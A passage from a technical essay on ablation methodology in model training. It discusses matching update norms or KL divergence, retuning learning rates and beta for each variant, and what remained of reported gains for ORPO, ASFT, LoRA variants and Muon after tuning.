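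In one experiment, researchers trained a small network with SGD on three artificial wave patterns whose gradient weights were in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100. The network learned the largest pattern about 50 times as fast as the smallest. Giving all three patterns the same scale eliminated this difference in speed, but rescaling the whole gradient to a norm of 1 at every update did not.

They then repeated the experiment with Adam. The network took about 10 updates to learn the largest pattern and 105 to learn the smallest, so the gap narrowed from about 50-fold to 10-fold. The gap also persisted when they rescaled the gradient under Adam. Stepka and colleagues concluded that the effect came from the composition of the gradient rather than its overall size.

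That conclusion is sound, but the norm-matched result was predictable. The researchers were comparing how fast one network learned different examples, and multiplying the whole gradient by one number can't change the relative weight of the examples in it. A loss ablation compares two separate runs, so matching the norms could plausibly remove the gap between them.

Javidnia (2026), in *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, matched steps by the progress available from them instead of by their length. Javidnia investigated why networks retain some new learning better than other new learning when they also have to preserve old behavior. Javidnia created six training signals from each of 750 saved states of three small networks, and these signals conflicted with the old behavior to different degrees.

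All six gradients had a norm of about 1, but steps of equal length could still lower the loss by different amounts. Javidnia therefore used bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible step sizes until every signal lowered its own loss by nearly the same amount, with an average difference of about 0.27%. Javidnia then limited how much the old outputs could change. With a method that removes the conflicting part of each update, the share of new learning that survived rose almost one for one with the signal's compatibility with the old behavior.

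Javidnia skipped states where the six signals could not be matched, so the result applies only to states where they could. The experiment also covers only single steps, not whole training runs.

Matching progress and matching step length can require opposite changes to the learning rate. In the earlier DPO example with a cosine of 0.8, deleting the rejected half lengthens the first SGD step but halves the growth of the preference margin. Matching the step length therefore requires a lower learning rate, while matching the margin's growth requires twice the original rate.

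### Partial matching in preference training

Neither of these studies involved preference training of language models. The closest work in that area matches coefficients or parts of an update rather than the length of the whole update. For example, Kruzhilov's learning-rate rule equalizes SGD updates between two forms of the DPO loss, but both forms contain the same terms.

Wang and colleagues varied the coefficients on DPO's chosen and rejected halves while keeping their sum at 2, so removing the rejected half doubles the coefficient on the chosen half. In the example with a cosine of 0.8, this raises the gradient norm from 6.3 to 20, which makes the first step under SGD 3.2 times as long. When the gradients of the two log probabilities have equal norms, doubling the remaining half preserves the step length only if those gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

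*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) comes closer to an ablation of the rejected term. It compared several ways of weakening the updates that push a model away from bad responses, and one comparison kept the total size of those updates equal. On number puzzles, the paper's selective method solved 15.7%, compared with 14.2% when all such updates were weakened equally and 14.0% when they were removed. These differences may be due to chance, since they come from a development sweep with two seeds. The matching also covers only the updates that push away from bad responses, so it can't be applied to a variant that has none.

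*Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, matched the total loss weight across variants but notes that this does not match the gradient. The same caveat applies to any preference ablation that keeps the sum of the coefficients fixed.

### Equal distance does not mean equal change in behavior

Some parameters affect outputs much more than others, so the direction of a change matters as well as its length. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, measured how much this matters for LoRA. Their method evens out the strength of a finished LoRA update across its learned directions, which also makes the update smaller. They tested it on 18 fine-tuned models and compared it with just shrinking each matrix's update.

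When the researchers shrank their method's updates to the same parameter norm as the edited ones, their method scored 1.4 points higher on the task the models were trained for. But the shrunken updates still changed the network's internal outputs more: the squared size of the change was a median of 2.9 times as large. When the researchers matched the size of that change instead, the difference in task scores was no longer statistically significant. An apparent advantage at equal parameter distance can therefore come from a larger change in what the network computes.

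The same experiment shows that displacement alone affects task scores. Shrinking the updates until their effect on internal outputs matched raised the average score by 4.7 points over the original fine-tuned models, without further training.

Parameter distance is also a weak predictor of forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for KL divergence. Some models forgot little despite large weight changes, while others forgot after only small ones.

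### Matching every update creates a new training method

A run that takes its directions from the reduced loss and its step lengths from the full loss uses a training method that nobody would choose for either loss alone. If it performs badly, the reason may be that the full loss's step lengths don't suit the new directions. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) treats grafting as a separate training recipe and chooses its learning rate independently, because grafting changes the update scale. Choosing the learning rate independently in an ablation would undo the match in update size, so a researcher has to decide whether to compare the variants at equal step sizes or at their best settings.

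Matching can also amplify noise. Suppose the remaining loss term is almost minimized, so its true gradient has a norm of 0.01, while differences between batches add noise with a norm of about 0.1. If the full loss still has a gradient norm of 1, matching multiplies the reduced gradient by about 10. Nearly all of each step is noise, and over 100 SGD updates this noise moves the parameters about 10 times as far as it would without matching.

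Fixed-length steps also prevent parameters from settling at a minimum. If the minimum is at 0, a parameter at 0.05 that moves by 0.1 each update will jump between 0.05 and −0.05 until the learning rate falls. Researchers can limit both problems by capping the rescaling factor or by matching norms averaged over many updates. If they use a cap, they should report how often it applied, because the step sizes weren't matched at those updates.

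### When to match parameters instead of KL

Matching update norms is better than matching KL divergence or final parameter distance for testing whether removing a loss term changed the score by changing the step length. The researcher sets the update norm directly, whereas the other two depend partly on what the model learned from the term.

Parameter distance is useful when sampling responses takes too much compute, when the KL estimate is too noisy, or when there is no obvious set of prompts on which to measure KL. It also works for models that output a single number, such as some forecasting models, which may have no output distribution to compare.

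KL is usually the better choice when the concern is forgetting or how much the model's behavior has changed. For most preference ablations, it makes sense to use KL for the main comparison and add one run with matched update norms to test whether step size explains the gap. The researcher should report the KL of that run too.

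## Retuning each variant before comparing

Matching variants on KL divergence or update size can still favor one of them, because the matched value may suit that variant better. Retuning avoids this problem because the researcher tunes each variant's hyperparameters separately, then compares the best results.

Most papers don't retune each variant before comparing them. *Learning Rate Matters* reviewed 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 presented results at one fixed learning rate. In *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024) compared ways of weighting the losses of a network that learns several vision tasks. They concluded that earlier papers ranked these methods inconsistently mainly because those papers hadn't tuned the learning rate for each method.

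### How retuning changes the gap

Suppose a researcher has tuned a preference loss, settled on a learning rate of 5e-7 (how configuration files write 0.0000005), and then deleted one term. This illustrative table shows the win rates from a wider search:

| Learning rate | Full loss | Reduced loss | Full minus reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5e-7 | 21% | 14% | 7 points |
| 5e-7 | 24% | 18% | 6 points |
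| 1e-6 | 22% | 22.5% | −0.5 points |
| 2e-6 | 15% | 23% | −8 points |
| 4e-6 | not run | 19% | |

At the original learning rate of 5e-7, the untuned gap is 6 points. When each loss runs at its own best rate, the tuned gap is 24 − 23 = 1 point. The surviving share, which is the tuned gap divided by the untuned gap, is 1/6, or about 17%. Xin (2026) introduced this measure in *Tune the Baseline First*, a study of the Muon optimizer. Most of the apparent effect came from running the reduced loss at a learning rate that was too low for it.

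If the grid had ended at 1e-6, the best score for the reduced loss would have been 22.5%, and the researcher would have reported a tuned gap of 1.5 points and a surviving share of 25%. That score would have been at the highest learning rate in the grid and still rising, a warning sign that the grid ended too low.

The surviving share also depends on the shared learning rate at which the researcher measures the untuned gap. At a shared rate of 1e-6, the untuned gap is −0.5 points, which makes the surviving share −200%. Papers should therefore report both gaps with the share, or only the gaps when the untuned gap is close to zero.

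### Which hyperparameters to search first

The learning rate is the first setting to retune, because it directly compensates for a change in step size and usually matters most. *Learning Rate Matters* shows this with PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the main components of the original weights. On mathematics problems, tuning only the batch size at a learning rate of 2e-5 gave at most 16.1% accuracy, while tuning only the learning rate gave about 20.6% at each of three batch sizes.

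The next settings to retune are beta and the coefficients on the remaining terms. It's best to search beta and the learning rate together, since the best value of one can depend on the other. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) did this for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points of Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training.

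If the deletion leaves only one term, its coefficient doesn't need a search under Adam, because changing it only rescales the loss.

Training length is the third setting to retune. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models began to overfit after about two epochs. A variant that learns faster may reach that point sooner. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best learning rate for short runs wasn't the best for longer ones, so a researcher who changes the training length should repeat at least part of the learning-rate search.

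Gradient clipping and weight decay can usually be tuned last. The clipping threshold is worth tuning if the training logs show that clipping occurs much more often in one variant than in another. Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that tuning weight decay had little effect compared with tuning the learning rate, and weight decay is very weak at typical fine-tuning learning rates.

### Choosing and extending the grid

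Learning rates multiply the update, so a grid should space them by a constant factor, and two is a reasonable default. Mahadik and colleagues started every model with learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 and betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, then extended the grid for individual models as needed. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) also uses factor-of-two steps, and optimal rates there are expected to agree only to within one step.

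This spacing can still be too coarse to measure a small gap between tuned variants. *Learning Rate Matters* tested plain LoRA on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model at rates about 1.8 times apart. Accuracy peaked at 20.5% and was about 0.7 points lower one step away in either direction. Two steps away, it was 2.9 points lower on the low side and 7.1 points lower on the high side.

In the illustrative table, a researcher could estimate each loss's peak score between the tested learning rates by fitting a parabola to its best score and the two neighboring scores, with the learning rate on a logarithmic scale. The estimated peaks are 24.0% for the full loss and 23.3% for the reduced loss, at about 1.5e-6. The tuned gap shrinks to 0.7 points and the surviving share to 11%. A fitted peak is only an estimate, so the researcher should fine-tune the model at that learning rate before reporting the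 score.

When the best value is at the edge of the grid, the researcher should add values beyond it until the score falls on both sides of the best one. Narrow grids often have this problem. In one comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried learning rates of 5e-7, 7e-7 and 1e-6, which span only a factor of two. Mahadik and colleagues ran a much larger search, but the best overall beta was still 0.01, the lowest value in the grid, for all five model sizes. They therefore describe 0.01 as preferred within the tested range, not as the optimum.

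Giving every variant the same hyperparameter grid is often unfair. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that changing the search ranges could reverse the ranking of optimizers. They point out that hyperparameters with the same name can need very different values in different methods, so they gave each optimizer its own ranges and checked that the best values were away from the edges. For an ablation, this means using the same spacing and number of points for each variant but centering each grid on that variant's best region.

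A search range can also be too wide. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) found that methods needing wide ranges were at a disadvantage in random search because those ranges contained many bad settings. A small first pass with widely spaced values can locate each variant's good region before the main search.

### Equal numbers of trials

The best score in a search is partly luck, and more so in a larger search. If all configurations are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the best of 4 runs is expected to score about 1.0 standard deviation above the true mean, and the best of 16 about 1.8.

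This bias matters in ablations because the full loss usually has an extra hyperparameter, the coefficient on the term under study. Trying four coefficients at four learning rates takes 16 runs, while the reduced loss needs only four. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the full loss's best run would lead by about 1.5 points on average even if the term did nothing, which is more than the tuned gap in the illustrative example.

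The reduced loss should therefore get 16 trials as well, for example at more learning rates or betas. Equal numbers of trials don't remove the bias completely. A variant with three almost equally good settings gets three chances at a lucky score, which raises its top score by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, while a variant with one clearly superior setting gets almost no such increase.

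Choi and colleagues argue that a fully tuned method can't do worse than another method it includes as a special case. A full loss of L1 + w · L2 includes the reduced loss at w = 0. If the reduced loss still wins when the search covers w and includes 0, that suggests noise or an inadequate search. If w stays fixed, the reduced loss can win because that value of w is harmful.

The argument also fails if deleting the term changes something else in the formula. For example, removing the rejected response from the original DPO formula changes the weight on each pair.

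### Selecting and scoring on different data

The researcher needs to choose the selection score before the search, because the best setting can depend on the score. Mahadik and colleagues found that their 4-billion-parameter model did better on chat evaluations with a learning rate of 4e-7, but better on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following with 2e-6.

Validation loss is a poor way to choose settings for DPO. Mahadik and colleagues measured the performance lost by choosing this way on a scale from 0 (the best setting in the grid) to 1 (the worst). The settings with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 on chat evaluations, and for the smallest model, that setting was the worst in the grid. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss ranked models usefully in supervised fine-tuning, as long as the model, dataset and training method stayed the same. Removing a loss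 term changes the loss itself, so researchers usually need a separate measure of quality.

After choosing the settings, the researcher should train each variant again with fresh seeds and score it on data not used to choose them. Otherwise, a variant may score well only because its original training run was lucky or because its settings happened to suit the prompts used for selection. Kirchdorfer and colleagues, for example, selected settings on validation data and then averaged test scores over five seeds.

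*Low-Order Explicit Hessian Imitation Method for Large-Scale Supervised Machine Learning* (2026) searched settings with one seed and reran the best candidates with two new seeds, but on some tasks it chose settings by their test scores. The paper argues that comparisons between methods remain valid because it tuned every method the same way. That is true only if choosing settings this way raised every method's score equally, which is unlikely when some methods have more near-tied settings than others.

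Detecting a small gap between retuned variants takes many seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, five independent seeds per variant give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the gap, so a 1-point gap would be indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take 32 seeds per variant. Using the same seeds and data order for both variants can reduce the number of seeds needed if runs that share a seed tend to score high or low together.

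Papers should also report the score at every learning rate, including failed runs, so that readers can check whether the grid covered each variant's peak. *Learning Rate Matters* has a table of the mean and standard deviation of three runs at each rate. The paper notes that many earlier papers that did tune the learning rate reported only their best result, which left it unclear whether their search ranges were adequate.

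### Reporting the score for each search budget

Which method scores best can depend on how many tuning trials each gets. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. In one of their examples, a simple text classifier outperformed a neural network when each had fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network did better with more.

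Their method reuses the scores from a single random search. With N scores sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate for a budget of n trials is:

expected best = sum over i of score i · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The part in brackets is the probability that score i is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the N results. For the four full-loss scores in the illustrative table (15, 21, 22 and 24) and a budget of two trials, the four probabilities are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the estimate is 22.25.

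Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average, because it can draw the same run twice. They instead average the best score over every possible set of n different runs, which gives 22.83 for the same four scores. They also found that the bootstrap, a common way to calculate confidence intervals, works badly here. In their simulations with a budget of 20 trials, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

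Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, developed confidence bands that have the stated coverage for the whole tuning curve. They tentatively suggest calling the evidence weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap, in each case over a substantial part of the budget range. They treat ablations as comparisons between models, so the same rule applies when comparing a full loss with a reduced one.

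Lourie and colleagues used 48 random trials per model in their main example and found that two samples of 25 trials could lead to opposite conclusions. Few researchers have the compute for 48 full preference-training runs per variant. These methods also assume random search, so they don't strictly apply to a grid of four or five learning rates. With such a small grid, publishing every score is more informative than fitting a budget curve.

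### The objection from cost

Retuning multiplies the number of training runs, but even a small sweep can catch a serious error. Testing half and double the original learning rate adds four runs to a comparison of two variants. In the illustrative example, the score of the reduced-loss variant would rise from 14% to 18% to 22.5% as the learning rate increased, and the gap between the variants would shrink from 6 points to 1.5. Because the score was still rising at the highest rate tested, the researcher would also have reason to try higher rates. If both variants had scored best at the original rate, the sweep would have supported the fixed-settings result.

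Partial runs can further reduce the compute needed for tuning. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings about 30% of the way through training with the final ranking. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smallest models, 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter one. These correlations are high enough to justify discarding poor settings early, but not choosing between close ones.

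Tuning on a smaller model saves even more when the best settings carry over. O'Neill and colleagues found that a learning rate of 1e-3 worked well for LoRA supervised fine-tuning on models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Using it everywhere raised the validation loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer*, which uses a method designed to make settings transfer, likewise found only a small penalty from tuning the learning rate on a 58-million-parameter model and using it on one with 483 million.

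DPO settings seem to transfer much less reliably. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the best of nine settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model. Settings also failed to transfer between two preference datasets for the larger models. They trained each setting with only one seed, so noise may have exaggerated some of these reversals. Still, anyone tuning a preference ablation on a small model should check the result with at least a short sweep on the target model. Both variants' best settings have to transfer, because a poorly chosen setting for either one changes the gap between them.

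### The objection that retuning answers a different question

Someone who plans to delete a term from a published recipe and change nothing else still needs the untuned gap. Retuning can also hide what a term does, because another setting may compensate for its removal. Suppose a term keeps the model from overfitting. Without it, the search may choose a lower learning rate or fewer epochs, which also limit overfitting. Google notes that a small learning rate can act as a regularizer by making optimization less effective. A tuned gap of zero would then mean that other settings can replace the term, not that the term had no effect. Each additional hyperparameter the researcher retunes is another possible substitute, so the paper should list all the retuned hyperparameters.

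The best settings may also leave the variants at different distances from the reference model. The sweep runs can also be used as the points on each variant's KL frontier, so checking this takes no further training.

### The value of a wider range

A loss term may be worth keeping even if it doesn't raise the best score. If it makes training work well over a wider range of learning rates, developers can do less tuning and are less likely to end up with a bad model. The difference between the variants' best scores after tuning doesn't measure this benefit, so researchers should also report how wide that range is for each variant.

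One way to measure the width of the good learning-rate range is to set a tolerance. O'Neill and colleagues count the learning rates that give a validation loss within 0.01 nats of the best. *Learning Rate Matters* marks the learning rates that reach about 90% of the highest accuracy. On the Gemma model with a batch size of 64, plain LoRA and PiSSA had peak accuracies of 20.5% and 20.7%, but the good range spanned a factor of about 3.2 for LoRA and 5.6 for PiSSA.

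Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, instead average how far the results fall short of the best:

learning-rate sensitivity = average of [min(final loss, initial loss) − best loss]

They calculate this average over seven learning rates from 3e-4 to 3e-1. Using the smaller of the final and initial losses keeps a single failed run from dominating the result. They warn that the measure can lose its meaning when a change to the training method also changes what the learning rate does. Deleting a loss term can do this by shifting the whole range of good learning rates up or down.

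A researcher can allow for this shift by centering the measurement on each variant's best learning rate. In the illustrative table, the average score across the best rate and its two neighbors is 1.7 points below the peak for the full loss and 1.5 points below for the reduced loss. The term therefore moved the good range to lower learning rates without widening it.

Plotting the expected best score against the number of search trials shows both whether a loss term raises the peak score and whether it widens the range of settings that work well. With one random trial, the expected score is the average over the search range, which favors a variant that works well across much of that range. The peak matters more as the number of trials grows. A developer who can run only one trial may therefore reasonably keep a term that a developer who can run many could drop.

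## What remained of reported gains after retuning

If ablations run without retuning often measure differences in tuning, the gap between two variants should shrink when researchers tune each one separately. A handful of studies on preference losses, LoRA, an optimizer and a robot controller publish enough results to check this. In most of them, the gap shrank by at least 80%, but several effects remained, some of them large.

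### Removing the supervised term from ORPO and ASFT

The closest case to a tuned ablation of a preference-loss term comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues. Two of the losses they studied, ORPO and ASFT, combine preference training with supervised training on the chosen response, so that developers can skip a separate supervised stage. Neither loss uses a reference model. Both score a response by its log odds, where p is the response's probability adjusted for length:

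s = log(p / (1 − p))

With w as the coefficient on the preference part, the two losses are:

ORPO loss = −log p(chosen) − w · log sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

ASFT loss = −log p(chosen) − w · [log sigmoid(s(chosen)) + log sigmoid(−s(rejected))]

The sigmoid of s is just p, so the ASFT loss simplifies to:

ASFT loss = −(1 + w) · log p(chosen) − w · log(1 − p(rejected))

ASFT's preference part also raises the probability of the chosen response, so deleting the supervised term lowers the coefficient on that response from 1 + w to w rather than to zero. With w at 1, the ratio of the chosen coefficient to the rejected one falls from 2:1 to 1:1.

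Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B for one epoch on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. They then trained it with each loss, with and without the supervised term, at three learning rates from 5e-7 to 1e-6. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at each version's best rate:

| Loss | With the supervised term | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 13.4% (at 1e-6) | 24.1% (at 5e-7) | +10.7 points |
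| ASFT | 11.4% (at 7e-7) | 16.4% (at 5e-7) | +5.0 points |

The reported uncertainty of each score is less than 1 point, so evaluation noise can't explain either change. Without the term, ORPO did about as well as DPO, which reached 23.4%. Scores also rose on Arena-Hard, another test with an AI judge, from 7.7% to 15.3% for ORPO and from 7.5% to 10.6% for ASFT.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because several of the best learning rates are at the edge of the grid. ORPO's full loss did best at the highest rate tested, and its reduced loss, without the term, did best at the lowest. A wider grid might therefore have narrowed the gap if the full loss did better at even higher rates, or widened it if the reduced loss did better at even lower ones. For ASFT, only the reduced loss did best at an edge, so a wider grid would be more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it.

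Another set of runs suggests that higher learning rates would not have closed ORPO's gap. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained the losses in their original form, directly on the base model, trying rates up to 1e-5, four values of w, and one or two epochs. ORPO reached 14.8% and ASFT 14.5%. These runs skipped the separate supervised stage, so they aren't a clean comparison, but even after this broader search ORPO trailed its reduced version by 9.3 points, while ASFT trailed its own by only 1.9.

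Gorbatovski and colleagues report only the best score for each version, so the size of the gap before tuning and how much of it survived are unknown. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that the effects of loss terms usually vanish after tuning. Because the experiment used Adam, the gradient's composition is a more likely cause than its overall size. One possible explanation is that the supervised term used part of every update to repeat the model's recent training on the same chosen responses.

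### The same two losses before and after tuning beta

The original ORPO and ASFT losses have no beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying s by beta inside each sigmoid, so a beta of 1 gives the original loss. For these experiments they also dropped the supervised term and started from a model that had already completed supervised training.

The comparison between the two losses then becomes an ablation of a single term, because ORPO's preference loss equals ASFT's plus one addition. At a beta of 1, that addition is:

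extra term = log[p(chosen) · (1 − p(rejected)) + p(rejected) · (1 − p(chosen))]

At other values of beta, sigmoid(beta · s) replaces p.

Gorbatovski and colleagues first found the best learning rate for each loss at a beta of 1, then searched over beta. On summaries of Reddit posts, using a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. On AlpacaEval 2, using the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.5 and 8.3 points. Subtracting these gains from the tuned scores gives the approximate gap at a beta of 1:

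| Task | ORPO and ASFT at beta 1 | Gap | ORPO and ASFT with beta tuned | Gap | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 83.2% and 43.8% | 39.4 points | 90.2% and 87.2% | 3.0 points | 8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 24.8% and 12.6% | 12.2 points | 28.3% and 20.8% | 7.4 points | 61% |

On the summarization task, comparing the losses at a beta of 1 would have made the extra term look indispensable, even with a tuned learning rate. Most of the gap between ORPO and ASFT arose because that beta suited ORPO much better. On AlpacaEval 2, most of the gap remained after retuning.

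The summarization results may exaggerate how much tuning closed the gap. Both tuned models won about 90% of their comparisons, which leaves little room for a difference between them, and both did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid. Even so, the share of the gain that remains after tuning depends on the task and model as well as on the loss term.

### The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses

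Gorbatovski and colleagues extended this search to eight preference losses, four pairwise (based only on the difference between the two responses' scores) and four pointwise. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO, which appear in the table below, are other relatives of DPO. The win rates are length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback:

| Loss | Type | Best win rate, 3B | Best win rate, 8B | Mean of top three settings, 8B | Best learning rate, 8B |
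|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% | 1e-6 (highest tested) |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 1e-6 (highest tested) |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% | 6e-7 (only rate tested) |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 5e-7 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 3e-7 (lowest tested) |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 3e-7 (lowest tested) |
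| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 3e-7 (lowest tested) |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 7e-7 |

Many of the differences that papers on these losses emphasize are small here. All eight losses are within about 1 point of each other on the 3-billion-parameter model, and the four pairwise losses are within 1.5 points of each other on the 8-billion-parameter model.

The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses remained after tuning on the larger model. Pairwise losses averaged 27.7% and pointwise losses 22.6%, a gap of 5.1 points, although the confidence intervals overlapped when the researchers plotted win rate against KL divergence. To test the gap in average scores, they compared it with the gaps from all 70 ways of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four. The actual division gave the largest gap, so p is 1/70, or 0.014.

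That is the lowest p-value this test can produce, and it means only that the top four losses were all pairwise. It does not show whether another training run would give the same ranking. The researchers obtained the same p-value on three other measures of the 8-billion-parameter models, but all four tests used the same models, so together they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

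The size of the gap is also uncertain. Three of the four pointwise losses did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest, so rates outside the grid might have improved any of them. ORPO and ASFT both peaked inside the grid, so their 7.4-point gap is less affected by this problem.

The pointwise losses trailed the pairwise losses despite having more chances at a lucky score, so an unequal search doesn't explain the result. The published grids cover about 18 combinations of beta and learning rate for DPO and for IPO, 24 for ORPO and 7 for SimPO, compared with 24 to 36 for each pointwise loss. The ranking also doesn't depend on one lucky run per loss. When each loss's top three settings are averaged, the lowest pairwise average (25.7%) is still well above the highest pointwise average (22.8%).

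On Mistral 7B, too, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On mathematics problems, which are scored without an AI judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged between 31.5% and 32.8% with the pairwise losses and about 31% with the pointwise ones. A 7-billion-parameter version showed no clear difference between the two kinds of loss.

The cleanest comparisons keep the scoring formula fixed and change only how the loss combines the two scores. With the AlphaPO scoring formula, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 31.6% of the problems in pairwise form and 29.2% in pointwise form. With the f-DPO formula, it solved 28.4% and 27.5%, respectively.

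Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest an explanation. Adding the same amount to both responses' scores usually changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Pointwise training may therefore use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't help rank the responses.

They tested this with a small network on artificial data, tuning the learning rate separately for each loss and network size and averaging over 1,000 runs. When the data had no prompt-specific shift in scores, the two types of loss were equally accurate at every size. When it did, pairwise losses were more accurate at intermediate sizes, but the gap closed once the network was large enough to do both jobs. This supports a real difference between the types, although a result from a network with a few hidden units may not hold for a language model.

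### LoRA variants at their best learning rates

Two re-evaluations of LoRA from 2026 cast much more doubt on reported gains. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* tested 20 variants. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained at a learning rate of 1e-6 scored 64.1% with LoRA-GA and 52.8% with plain LoRA. At 1e-4, plain LoRA reached 75.5%, and the best variant, LoRA+, reached 75.6%. The paper used one fixed random seed, so the 0.1-point difference is not evidence that LoRA+ is better.

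A second experiment in the paper, with a LoRA rank of 128, shows two ways to remove LoRA-GA's advantage. One is to tune the learning rate, and the other is to increase the fixed factor that multiplies LoRA's update to the weights:

| Method | GSM8K at 1e-5 | Best GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-GA | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Plain LoRA, scaling factor 0.125 | 61.9% | 76.1% |
| Plain LoRA, scaling factor 2 | 72.0% | 76.6% |

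At a learning rate of 1e-5, LoRA-GA leads the first version of plain LoRA by 8.8 points. When each method uses its best learning rate, LoRA-GA trails by 0.3 points, so about −3% of the original lead remains. Multiplying LoRA's scaling factor by 16 also removes the lead at 1e-5.

LoRA-GA probably learns faster at low learning rates because its two matrices start larger, so each AdamW step changes their product more. Larger matrices also increase the gradients, and the paper attributes LoRA-GA's early advantage to these larger initial gradients. But the runs used AdamW, so larger gradients alone should not make the steps longer.

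*Learning Rate Matters* measured how sharply the loss curved at the start of training. With higher curvature, a step of a given size overshoots more easily, so the best learning rate is lower. On a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, LoRA-GA had up to 100 times the curvature of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate was about 18 times lower. PiSSA had about 10 times the curvature of plain LoRA, and its best learning rate was about 10 times lower.

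The paper tested nine LoRA variants and averaged three runs per setting. On the Qwen3 model, the best scores of all ten methods, including plain LoRA, were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. For four of the variants on larger Llama 2 models, the spread was at most 1.8 points. By comparison, PiSSA's developers had reported an improvement of around 10% on GSM8K.

Whether PiSSA appears to beat plain LoRA depends on the learning rate they share. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with a batch size of 64, PiSSA led by 4.6 points at a learning rate of 2e-5 and trailed by 4.3 points at 1.1e-3. When each method used its own best learning rate, PiSSA led by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

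Some gains remained after retuning. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, a LoRA variant called RaSA peaked at 81.4% and plain LoRA at 79.7%. About half of this lead comes from one small task, on which RaSA scored the same 56.3% as several training runs that had clearly failed. Its average lead on the other eight tasks is 0.9 points. *Learning Rate Matters* also cites LoRA-One, whose developers reported an improvement of about 2% after a thorough learning-rate search.

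Some differences depended on the LoRA rank. On mathematics, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.7 points at ranks 32 and below, then led by 0.3 points at rank 256. So a conclusion from a tuned comparison at one rank may not hold at another.

### Muon's weight decay

Xin directly measured the share of the gain that survived retuning for a change to weight decay in Muon, an optimizer for the weight matrices of large language models. Standard weight decay keeps its coefficient constant during training. The modified version reduces the coefficient as the learning rate falls, so decay becomes much weaker toward the end. With the schedule in Xin's main runs, the modified version applies about 73% as much total decay as the standard one.

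At the shared setting, weight decay was too strong for both versions, so the version that applied less of it did better. Xin then tuned the learning rate and weight decay together for each version. On the smallest model, the best product of learning rate and decay coefficient was 0.19 times the shared value for constant decay and 0.26 times that value for the modified version.

Xin measured prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. Retuning shrank the gap from 0.035 to 0.0026, so 7.4% of it remained. The apparent compute saving fell from 1.52 times to 1.03 times.

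The small gain that remained after retuning seems to be real. The modified version did better in all four pairs of runs with matching seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for its advantage runs from 0.0018 to 0.0034. The gain's practical value is less certain because the interval extends below 0.002, the threshold for practical significance that Xin set in advance.

Xin also tuned the product alone on three model sizes. The sizes below count active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token:

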